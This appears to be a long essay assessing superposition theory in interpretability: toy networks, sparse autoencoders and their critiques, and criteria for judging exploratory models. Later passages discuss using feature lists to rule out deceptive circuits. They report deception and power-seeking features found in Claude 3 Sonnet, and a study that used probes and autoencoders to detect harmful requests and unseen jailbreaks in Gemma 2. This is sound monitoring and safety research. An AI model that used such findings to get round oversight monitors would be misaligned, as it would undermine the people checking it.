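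Polysemantic neurons do not establish that a model has more features than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which some neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random initialization can happen to align two features with the same neuron, and training can preserve that overlap if noise or a penalty pushes the activations to be sparse. Such overlaps are likely even when neurons far outnumber features. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron.

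A neuron can come to represent several unrelated features even when the network has enough dimensions to represent them separately, which is known as incidental polysemanticity. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified networks, so it may be rare in language models, but a polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of a shortage of dimensions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points to a simpler source of error. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may just be responding to the word "bank". Earlier studies of polysemantic neurons had not checked whether the inputs shared a word.

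*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets a higher standard of evidence than overlapping directions, because researchers would also have to show that they can recover more features from the activations than there are dimensions. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet seem to come close, since nearly 12 million live features must far exceed the width of the model. But the researchers chose how many candidate features to train, and training more candidates produced more live features. Anthropic also did not publish the model's size, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of features per dimension.

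It is also unclear whether an interpretable candidate is something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 candidate features from each autoencoder. A separate language model described each feature, then tried to use the description to recognise the tokens that activate it. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. As a control, they also replaced each token's embedding with a fresh random vector every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

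Random networks can do well on this test because they inherit structure from the text. Suppose that h = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly inactive features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying h by any matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z

which contains the same sparse features with new directions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with ReLUs also seemed to preserve this structure. The outputs of random layers were in fact fairly sparse whatever the inputs were. This is a problem for anyone who treats an autoencoder's success as a sign of superposition, as Gorton and Lewis did with image classifiers.

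In the later layers of the trained Pythia models, however, candidate features became less tied to single tokens, while those from the random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore concluded that average interpretability scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned features. They did not conclude that autoencoders find nothing. Their result does little to weaken the evidence from the steering experiments on Claude, since a random network has no sensible behaviour to steer.

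In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) returned to invented features so that they could compare what an autoencoder found with the truth. They gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and tested four types of autoencoder. All four had the correct number of candidate features and were set to target the correct number of active ones. When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance.

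In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. TopK then recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. The figure for Claude 3 Sonnet was at least 65 percent, which an autoencoder could reach while missing most of the features. However, recovering features may be harder in this test than in real activations. By the compressed-sensing formula, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 requires on the order of 20 × ln(160), or about 100 dimensions, and the test activations had only about that many.

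Korznikov and colleagues also used activations from real language models. They compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones, in which they kept either the directions or the activation patterns at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of making targeted edits to the model. In one restricted version, each direction could move from its random starting point until its cosine similarity with that point fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. Even so, the high scores do not show that the ordinary autoencoders had found the model's own features.

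The amount of superposition in a language model is even harder to establish than its existence, because it depends on the number, frequency and importance of the model's features, which remain unknown. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear as models grow, affect a constant share of features or increase. The toy networks are compatible with text containing either a fixed stock of useful features or an endless supply of rarer ones. In the first case, a wide enough model can give each feature its own dimension. In the second, a wider model can represent more features and still have just as much superposition.

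### Whether each feature is a single direction

In the toy network, every feature is a single number, usually drawn independently of the others, and the network stores it along one direction. The researchers built this assumption into the data, so the network provides no evidence that real features are like this.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes exceptions. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to search for features that occupy several dimensions and do not break down into separate one-dimensional features. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles. If the days have numbers k from 0 to 6, then day k lies at the point

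(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The two coordinates of a point on the circle are not independent features, since their squares always add up to 1. A circle is convenient for arithmetic on days of the week because going forward three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a full turn, and Sunday leads back to Monday without a special rule. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to add days or months this way. To accommodate such cases, the researchers revised the superposition hypothesis to allow features with more than one dimension.

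Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which looks a lot like a polygon from a toy network. Chen and colleagues found that features that never occur together can settle at the corners of a regular polygon, so the seven days could be seven such features in superposition. The main clue that they are something more is that language models put them in calendar order, whereas nothing in a toy network with interchangeable features favours one order of the corners over another. This is not conclusive, because Prieto and colleagues' network put the months in calendar order just by using correlations between words.

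Another way to tell the two apart is to look at what lies between the days. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time, as expected if the whole ring has a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disagrees. It tests Llama 3.1 8B on 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

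If the model represents uncertainty by moving along the ring, its activations should stay at the same distance from the centre. If it instead has seven separate directions and mixes two of them, the activations should cut across the inside of the ring. An equal mixture of neighbouring days lies at 0.90 of the ring's radius, which is hard to distinguish from the ring, but an equal mixture of days three apart lies at 0.22 of the radius. The prompts cover pairs of days one, two and three apart.

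Independence between features is a separate assumption, and it affects what sparse autoencoders find. Suppose two perpendicular features are often active together with equal strength. An autoencoder incurs a lower penalty if it adds a candidate for the combination, by the same arithmetic that made the penalty lower for one candidate than for two. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) develops this reasoning into a general theory that covers two known faults of autoencoders, splitting (one feature turns into several narrower ones) and hedging (one candidate blends features that tend to appear together).

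According to the theory, these faults depend on how often features occur together, whether or not they are correlated. Two independent features that are each active 90 percent of the time still occur together 81 percent of the time. Earlier work had associated splitting with large autoencoders, but the theory implies that both faults can also appear in small ones.

Splitting makes it difficult to say how many features there are. The three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet contained one, two and eleven features for San Francisco. The toy network cannot show which number is right, because the researchers chose its number of features themselves. *Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the further difficulty that a large model may spread one feature over several layers, which cannot happen in a network with a single hidden layer. An autoencoder that reads only one layer would then capture only part of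 the feature.

### Whether training could eliminate superposition

In a short passage headed "Phase Changes as Cause For Hope", Elhage and colleagues suggested that researchers might be able to remove superposition entirely, not just reduce it. If superposition is a phase, they argued, "there's a regime where it totally doesn't exist". If researchers could push a model into that regime, "it seems likely it can be totally eliminated".

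The toy networks support part of this. They don't use superposition when the data is dense. Elhage and colleagues could also remove it on sparse data by adding λ‖h‖₁ to the loss, a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations similar to the one in a sparse autoencoder. This raised the loss because the networks dropped features below a certain importance.

The toy networks do not show that a capable language model could work in the regime without superposition. Researchers cannot make rare facts common, so they would have to change the model or its training instead. Later work found that toy networks with sparse, equally important features never gain from avoiding superposition, which suggests that such changes could hurt performance. Even a sharp boundary between the regimes is no help if every competitive model has superposition. It matters less that some of the boundaries turned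 out to be gradual, because a region without superposition can exist either way.

Elhage and colleagues expected lost performance to be the main obstacle to removing superposition. They thought a model without superposition might need several times as many neurons to perform as well as a model with it. They saw mixture-of-experts models as a possible solution, because developers are limited by computation rather than the number of neurons, and these models can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. They predicted that such models would have less superposition, and Chaudhari and colleagues' small experiments later gave this prediction some support.

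Partial reduction should be much cheaper. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that a trained model has roughly the amount of superposition, s*, that minimises its loss. Near a smooth minimum, the loss at another amount s is approximately

L(s) ≈ L(s*) + c(s − s*)²

where c is a constant. A reduction one tenth as large therefore costs about one hundredth as much. This is a reason to expect that developers could make models slightly easier to interpret almost for free, but it gives no reason to expect that they could remove superposition altogether at a low price.

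Removing superposition might not be enough to make single neurons interpretable, since incidental polysemanticity could remain. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a model without superposition would be useful even if it performed poorly, because researchers would know its features, as they do in a toy network, and could use it to study superposition in ordinary models.

### Whether a complete list could rule out harmful behaviour

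Elhage and colleagues' larger hope was to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, even in situations nobody had thought to test. They proposed to "identify and enumerate over all features". They thought that being able to make statements about every feature would be "a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuits don't exist".

*Toy Models of Superposition* explains in a footnote that a complete list of features should help support specific claims, such as that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits. The goal is not to show that a model has no feature for deception, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception, just as a person who never lies knows what a lie is. Claims about circuits require a map of the connections between features as well as a list of them, and interference weights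 make the connections hard to interpret.

The toy network's list of features is complete because the researchers wrote it. A complete list for a language model would require a method that finds every feature and a way to know when it has found them all. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports clear evidence of missing features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, and dozens of streets in many of them, but its researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in their largest autoencoder.

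For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the researchers found that whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training data. An autoencoder with N live features had about a 50% chance of containing a feature for a concept that makes up slightly less than one in N tokens. The largest autoencoder therefore had about that chance for a concept that appears once in roughly 12 million tokens. The same chance for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

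The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows faster than the number of features. It is proportional to the number of candidate features, N, multiplied by the number of training steps. If the autoencoder has to see each concept a fixed number of times, the number of steps must also grow in proportion to N, so total computation grows as N². Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much computation, if the share of dead features stayed the same. The researchers thought it likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model had. They had no estimate of how many features there were, and wondered whether "all the features" was even the right way to think about it.

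This shortfall is especially serious when the aim is to rule out a mechanism in a model. Ordinary testing would miss a mechanism that operates only in rare circumstances, and an autoencoder is least likely to include that kind too. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with invented features shows the same bias towards common features even when the autoencoder has enough candidates for every feature.

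A list can also lack a concept that matters for safety even when the model plainly represents it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model, on 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 final test prompts from different sources. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are text designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, and the final test used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Other prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters.

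Smith and colleagues compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a classifier that uses one direction in the activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. No single autoencoder feature could properly separate even the training prompts. Combinations of about 20 features could, but did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the combinations to do better there, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than one that uses the whole activation vector.

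Smith and colleagues then trained probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probes' performance on unfamiliar prompts fell by about 0.05, or 0.04 when the autoencoder was further trained on chat data, so the autoencoders were discarding some of the relevant information. The team could not tell how much of the problem lay with the autoencoders, because harmful intent may be a mixture of many features rather than a basic feature of the model. After this and similar results from other groups, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

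The result counts against the list more than against the idea that features are directions. The information was available along a single direction, as one would expect if the model represented it linearly. But researchers can train a probe only for a property they have already thought of and can give examples of, and a complete list was meant to include properties nobody had thought of.

Greenspan and colleagues suggest another way to get guarantees, by setting an upper limit on how much the details left out of a description can affect the model. They want to adapt renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to decide which small-scale details they can safely ignore. If this worked, a safety argument could hold even if the description were incomplete. This is still a research agenda, and nobody has used the method to produce such a limit for a large language model.

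### What an incomplete list can do

Finding a feature and showing that it changes a model's behaviour is good evidence that the model contains something like that feature, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it is absent. Incomplete lists of features are therefore more useful for discovering features than for ruling them out, and the practical successes of sparse autoencoders are mostly discoveries.

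During their unsuccessful project, Smith and colleagues looked at which autoencoder features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and found that one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, because all the harmful prompts were instructions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before training their probes. The autoencoders therefore contributed to the linear probe's success, since the probe might otherwise have learned to detect punctuation.

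In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on a wide range of classification datasets and found that simpler methods usually did as well or better. They used autoencoder features to detect problems in a dataset, but got similar results without autoencoders. In a post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

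*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also lists other researchers' successes with autoencoders. Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features to find and remove bias in a classifier. Smith and Brinkmann found undesirable features in a preference model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer and is used to train chatbots. Karvonen and colleagues found that, when labelled examples were scarce, autoencoders worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Each study examined one example in detail, and the comparison methods varied in quality.

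Anthropic's researchers reported that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, which Smith and colleagues did not see in their own task. *Scaling Monosemanticity* argues more generally that although training an autoencoder is expensive, it has to happen only once, and researchers can then look up which features are active on any prompt without deciding beforehand what to look for. Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet were for deception, flattery, the pursuit of power and security flaws in code. The researchers who found them warned against reading too much into this, because a model can have a feature for lying without being inclined to lie. They thought it more informative to study when such features become active, for instance during a jailbreak or when someone asks the model about its goals.

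## How to judge whether an exploratory model succeeded

Toy networks cannot show how much superposition a frontier model has, so judging their success requires a standard other than accuracy. Philosophers who write about exploratory research say more about how to explore well than about how to decide, years later, whether a particular model was worthwhile.

### Influence

Influence is the easiest measure of success to check, and the toy networks were very influential. Greenspan and colleagues treat the path from toy networks to sparse autoencoders as a case study of how a theoretical idea can reach practice. Researchers made that move by borrowing dictionary learning, a technique from compressed sensing that finds a large set of directions and describes each data point with only a few of them. Mainstream interpretability researchers adopted autoencoders less than a year after the 2022 paper.

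Greenspan and colleagues cite some evidence that autoencoders fit real models. For example, an autoencoder's directions compress a transformer's activations more efficiently than principal component analysis or random directions with matching statistics. They also admit that the meaning of "feature" changed. In the toy network, a feature is a known part of the input, because the researchers put it there. In an autoencoder, a feature is a direction that helps rebuild the activations, and researchers assume, often without much argument, that it stands for a single concept.

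Greenspan and colleagues attach a condition to this favourable account, writing that the value of toy models "disappears if insights fail to transfer in realistic settings". If an insight is a claim about behaviour, such as the claim that features form pentagons, then the toy networks' value depends on how well they represent large networks. But an insight can also be a concept, which transfers if researchers can use it to investigate a real network, even if that network turns out to behave differently from the toy one.

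An idea can also be influential without being good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a case in which two groups studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and published plausible accounts of the mechanism that contradict each other. We could not tell which account is right by counting how many readers each one has.

### A stricter standard

To choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, separately from properties that researchers happen to value. One property on their list is fruitfulness, which they define as the probability that an explanation assigns to data nobody had when the explanation was devised. They compare it to a network's performance on examples outside its training set. Gelfert uses the word more broadly, for any exploratory step that leads research somewhere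 useful.

Another is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose that an explanation takes 10 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, it scores −3 − 10 = −13. Someone adds a special exception that raises the probability to 1/2 but takes another 4 bits to state. The score falls to −1 − 14 = −15, so the exception isn't worth its cost. If it had taken only 1 bit, the score would have risen to −12, and the original explanation would not have been hard to vary.

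Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that explanations based on sparse autoencoders do badly here. Some of an autoencoder's features have little effect on what the model does next, so they act as free parameters. Researchers can also add candidate features whenever the reconstruction is poor, without giving any other reason.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), sets four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace a continuous causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. An explanation of why the toy network stores five features as a pentagon can meet all four. Explanations that appeal to superposition in a language model's neuron usually can't yet, because nobody has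 identified all the features that are supposed to share the neuron.

This standard is too strict for exploratory models because it applies to explanations. "Interference" and "privileged basis" are concepts, so they are neither true nor false and don't assign probabilities to data. But the standard does apply to the claims researchers make using these concepts.

### Exploring well and choosing well

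Feest and Devezer offer standards for exploratory research. They were responding to a debate in psychology, where many published findings had failed to replicate. Reformers asked researchers to register their hypotheses in advance and label all other analysis as exploratory, and some reformers were willing to accept statistically invalid tests and selective reporting under that label. Feest and Devezer object that exploration needs a plan and reliable equipment, just as an Arctic expedition does. They argue that researchers should vary conditions systematically, state their assumptions openly and search the space of possibilities thoroughly, so they have to include unremarkable results as well as surprising ones.

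Elhage and colleagues did well by these standards. They varied density and importance over a grid, gave reasons for their main assumptions about the data, and disclosed some of the gaps in their search. For example, when they calculated the best way to store three features in two dimensions, they compared four arrangements and said they had left out a fifth, a triangle in which all three features share the plane. Triangles appeared in their larger networks.

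Good conduct does not guarantee a discovery, however. A well-planned expedition can return with nothing, and a careless one can stumble on something important.

Heuristic appraisal, Nickles's term for judging whether an idea deserves time and money, comes before judging success. In 2022 the appraisal of toy networks would have been favourable, because they took little compute to train and polysemantic neurons were obstructing a whole style of research. These would have been good reasons to train the networks even if researchers had then learned nothing from them. Heuristic appraisal can therefore justify starting or continuing a line of research, but it cannot show that the research succeeded.

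Gelfert's criterion, fruitfulness, applies to results. He thinks researchers can often agree, sometimes quite easily, on whether an exploratory step was fruitful, although the criteria differ between fields. He does not say what they should check.

### Five tests

None of these writers proposes the following tests, which combine their ideas and go beyond them in several places.

1. Added content. With the model, researchers can say something that they could not say, or could not say exactly, before. Steinle made finding better concepts an aim of exploratory experiments, but he did not set out how to divide the credit between a study and its predecessors.
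2. Outside measurement. Researchers can measure what the concept describes in systems other than the model. Feest and Devezer endorse the psychologist Paul Meehl's view that concepts and measuring instruments improve together. The requirement that the instrument work outside the model is new.
3. Robustness. The concept still applies after researchers change the model's details. This extends Steinle's systematic variation, which he described as a way to find regularities, into a way to judge the concepts that come out of it.
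4. Risk. People can use the concept to make predictions that could fail. This comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Gelfert warns that it would have been misguided to hold Turing's model to the standards of hypothesis testing at several points in its history, so the test applies to later uses of a concept and not to the model when it first appears.
5. Independent evidence. At least some of the evidence that the concept applies to a system comes from methods that do not already assume it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are sparse and linear. They do not conclude that its success is weak evidence for that theory, but this seems to follow.

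The table applies the tests to the three concepts and, for comparison, to polytope geometry, the finding that features in the toy networks lie at the corners of polytopes. A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as a pentagon or a tetrahedron.

| Test | Interference | Phase change | Privileged basis | Polytope geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | Partly | Yes | Little | Yes |
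| Outside measurement | Yes, where feature directions are known | Hardly | Yes | Not so far |
| Robustness | Yes, but it is not always harmful | Yes for the three outcomes, no for sharp boundaries | Yes, with a wider definition | Only under small changes |
| Risk | Yes, with mixed results | Yes, mainly in small networks | Yes, and an important prediction failed | Yes, in small networks |
| Independent evidence | Yes for output layers, less for hidden layers | Too little to judge | Yes | None so far |

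### Reasons for the verdicts

Interference is rated "partly" for added content because engineers and mathematicians already understood overlapping signals. The toy network added an account of how interference depends on the overlap's sign, the bias and how often two features occur together. Outside the toy model, interference is easy to measure in an output layer, where each class or token has a known direction and researchers can calculate the overlaps directly. In a hidden layer, they have to estimate the directions first, usually with an autoencoder, so the evidence is less independent. The definition of interference still applies when the size, data or activation function changes, but the assumption that interference is always harmful does not hold.

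Researchers have also made risky predictions with the concept. Stevinson and colleagues' predictions of the side effects of attacks held up only in classifiers with a very narrow last layer, which showed roughly where other causes take over. Elhage and colleagues raised the question of whether polysemantic neurons combine features at random, which researchers could test in real networks. If they do, two networks trained on the same data would combine different features, and researchers could detect polysemantic neurons by comparing the networks. But in the toy networks, correlations between features strongly influenced which of them shared a dimension. If large networks behave the same way, two of them should combine some of the same features, and finding no such tendency would count against extending the toy results to them.

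The concept of phase change does better at adding something new, because the phase diagrams of compressed sensing did not show what happens to a single feature. Its main weakness is that it is hard to measure outside the toy model. Nobody can yet place a language model's features on the diagram, and the floor that Sarkar and Deka found in the loss of narrow networks is only suggestive evidence. The classification of features as dropped, sharing dimensions or having their own dimension has remained useful in other networks, though many of the sharp boundaries between these classes became gradual.

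Chen and colleagues calculated how much data would make a hexagon more probable than a pentagon, a risky prediction about phase change that proved nearly right. The equivalent test for a capable language model would be to push it into a regime without superposition, which Elhage and colleagues hoped might be possible. Nobody appears to have done this, so the most consequential prediction remains untested.

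The toy network added little to the concept of a privileged basis, because the term, the definition and the rotation argument already existed in 2021. Its main contributions were a clear demonstration and the discovery that a network can work around its own ReLU. But the concept has been useful in language models, where it helped researchers trace the unexpected special axes of the residual stream largely to the optimiser. The tests used, kurtosis and random rotation, assume nothing about sparse features, so this evidence is independent of the toy model. However, an axis can be special by this measure without having a meaning.

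Polytope geometry has the most new content of the four. Elhage and colleagues describe the shapes as unexpected and thought they could greatly help in understanding real models if anything about them held there. They were also encouraged that small differences between features only stretched a pentagon, since real features are surely unequal. Later work was less encouraging. The regular shapes need features that are nearly equal and independent, and networks with a different task stored features in one large group without forming those shapes. The closest match researchers have found in a language model is the ring of weekdays, whose calendar order suggests a different cause. The idea could still be tested if someone recovered most of the features in one layer of a language model, since polytope geometry implies that their dimensionalities would cluster at simple fractions.

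The five tests answer two different questions, so their verdicts should not be added into one score. Added content shows how much credit the toy networks deserve for a concept, and the other four tests show how good the concept is. Polytope geometry came almost entirely from the toy networks but has been of little use elsewhere. Privileged basis has been very useful elsewhere, but the toy networks added little to it. A toy network succeeds as an exploratory model only if the same concept does reasonably well on both counts. Interference does, and phase change may if researchers find a way to measure it in large models. Privileged basis is therefore weaker support than interference or phase change for the thesis that the toy networks mainly supplied and sharpened concepts.

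### Waiting for success

A study of angelfish revived Turing's model 43 years after he published it. Anyone who had applied the test of outside measurement in 1990 would have judged the model a failure shortly before biologists took it up again. But if success can come that late, a defender of any exploratory model can always say it needs more time, and no such model can ever fail.

However, a verdict on a model can be correct when it is made, even if the model succeeds later. In 1990 it was correct to say that nobody had measured Turing's mechanism in an animal. It would have been a mistake to conclude that nobody should work on the model any more, but that question belongs to heuristic appraisal, which depends on what resources the work needs and what it might yield. A model can fail all five tests today and still deserve a few people's time. Gelfert says that exploration offers the hope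 of lasting application to real systems without requiring or guaranteeing it.

The defender should also be able to name the obstacles that have kept the model from succeeding so far. In Turing's case, the obstacles that Gelfert lists include computers too weak to simulate fine patterns and the lack of any observed pair of chemicals that behaved as Turing proposed. People could have named both at the time. For polytope geometry, the obstacle is the lack of a method for recovering most of the feature directions in a layer. If someone invented one and the dimensionalities turned out to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, the geometry would have failed for that network, and its defenders could no longer appeal to the missing method.

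Greenspan and colleagues do something similar for their own proposal, a toy model of how features combine at different scales. They expect that discarding a network's fine details will have little effect on its large-scale behaviour. They list possible reasons why it might instead do serious damage, such as a wrong choice of scale or a detail that looks negligible but isn't. In most of these cases they would repair the method, but they accept that some failures might show that the guarantees they want can't be achieved. Such a list makes it harder, though not impossible, to explain away every bad result.

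A defender might still rescue a model by changing what it is about, as biologists did when they extended Turing's model from pairs of chemicals to interacting cells. The standard of being hard to vary helps to judge such a change. The revised claim was simpler, since it no longer required two chemicals, only local activation and long-range inhibition. It could also still have been proved wrong, if the missing piece of a stripe had grown back in place. A revision that added a new exception for each species would have been much less convincing.

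The Turing case is also a poor guide to how often neglected models are revived. Philosophers study it because researchers returned to the model, and they have little reason to write about elegant models from 1952 that stayed neglected. Without knowing how many of those there were, nobody can use the case to estimate the chance that a model neglected today will be revived.

### Reputation

Researchers may have adopted the toy models' vocabulary because of who proposed it. The toy networks came from a well-funded company, and Christopher Olah, the 2022 paper's corresponding author, was also the first author of the 2020 article that Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit with founding mechanistic interpretability. Some of those who used the vocabulary had also helped propose it. Greenspan and colleagues cite two 2023 papers for the step from toy networks to autoencoders on language models. Anthropic's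 *Towards Monosemanticity* shares seven authors with the 2022 paper, while the other, by Cunningham and colleagues, shares none.

The objection is a good reason not to treat influence as success. None of the five tests depends on the number of citations or users, so a concept from an unknown laboratory could pass them all. Turing's case suggests that reputation does not guarantee uptake, and that uptake can understate a model's merit as well as overstate it. He was already an eminent mathematician in 1952, but biologists made little use of his model for decades, partly because his mathematical style was foreign to them.

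But reputation can affect the tests indirectly. People build instruments for concepts they have heard of, vary the details of models they know, and publish failed predictions when readers care about them. An obscure concept may fail the test of outside measurement only because nobody tried to measure it. The comparison in the table is fair in this respect, since all four ideas appeared in the same paper and had roughly the same audience. Reputation can't explain why interference did better outside the toy networks than polytope geometry did, but it might explain why people tested these four ideas instead of some rival account of polysemantic neurons.

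### Misdirection

A concept can be fruitful in every sense so far and still do harm, by leading a whole field to look for one kind of structure and overlook others. In *Cultures of Modelling*, Gelfert recounts a small example from physics, Peierls's story about Peter Debye's model of how much heat a solid absorbs as it warms. Debye built his formula to be right near absolute zero and to give the right total number of vibrations in the crystal. It only interpolates between these two constraints, but it works so well that many physicists came to trust it everywhere. When measurements on beryllium showed a hump relative to the curve, some researchers took this to mean that the metal was undergoing a transformation, although they had no good reason to expect the curve to be exact there.

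Interpretability researchers have many chances to make the same mistake. When they find connections in a language model between features that never occur together, they can call them interference weights. When an autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of the activations, they can blame features it hasn't found yet and train a larger one. Either explanation may be right, but both assume that the toy network's account of how features are represented holds for the language model. They treat any mismatch as a fact about the language model, when the account itself may be wrong.

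The tools can make this worse. An autoencoder describes activations as sparse sums of directions whether or not the model represents information that way, so researchers who use nothing else will keep finding such sums. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, even the choice between types of autoencoder carries assumptions. TopK autoencoders keep only the strongest few activations, which makes sense only if features are seldom important when weakly active. Greenspan and colleagues think that researchers who assume linear features probably miss structure that is context-dependent, hierarchical or nonlinear.

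Giving up such concepts would not solve the problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every interpretation relies on some theory, and that people are most likely to hold a bad one when they believe they hold none. A more useful test is whether a concept helps researchers notice when it doesn't apply. The concept of a privileged basis did, because it gave researchers a definite expectation about the residual stream, which the outliers contradicted. Researchers misread the beryllium data because they had lost track of which parts of the curve were based on physics and which were filler. The toy network also contains filler, such as the uniform feature values and the independence of features. Elhage and colleagues labelled much of it, and later users have to keep track of what was labelled.

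The test of independent evidence is meant to catch this kind of error, and it gives some cause for concern because, outside output layers, most of the evidence about interference and feature directions in large models comes from autoencoders or similar tools. Steering experiments help, because a model's behaviour could fail to change as expected, but researchers usually take the steering directions from an autoencoder. Interpretability researchers also cannot test what they would have found if they had spent the years since 2022 looking for something else.

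There are signs that the field is still progressing. Researchers found the ring of weekdays by searching for multidimensional features, which the original picture left out. Greenspan and colleagues want to use the 2022 paper's method to get from a toy model to a practical tool again, but with a different definition of "feature". Theirs does not assume that features are linear directions, which was one of the paper's central assumptions.
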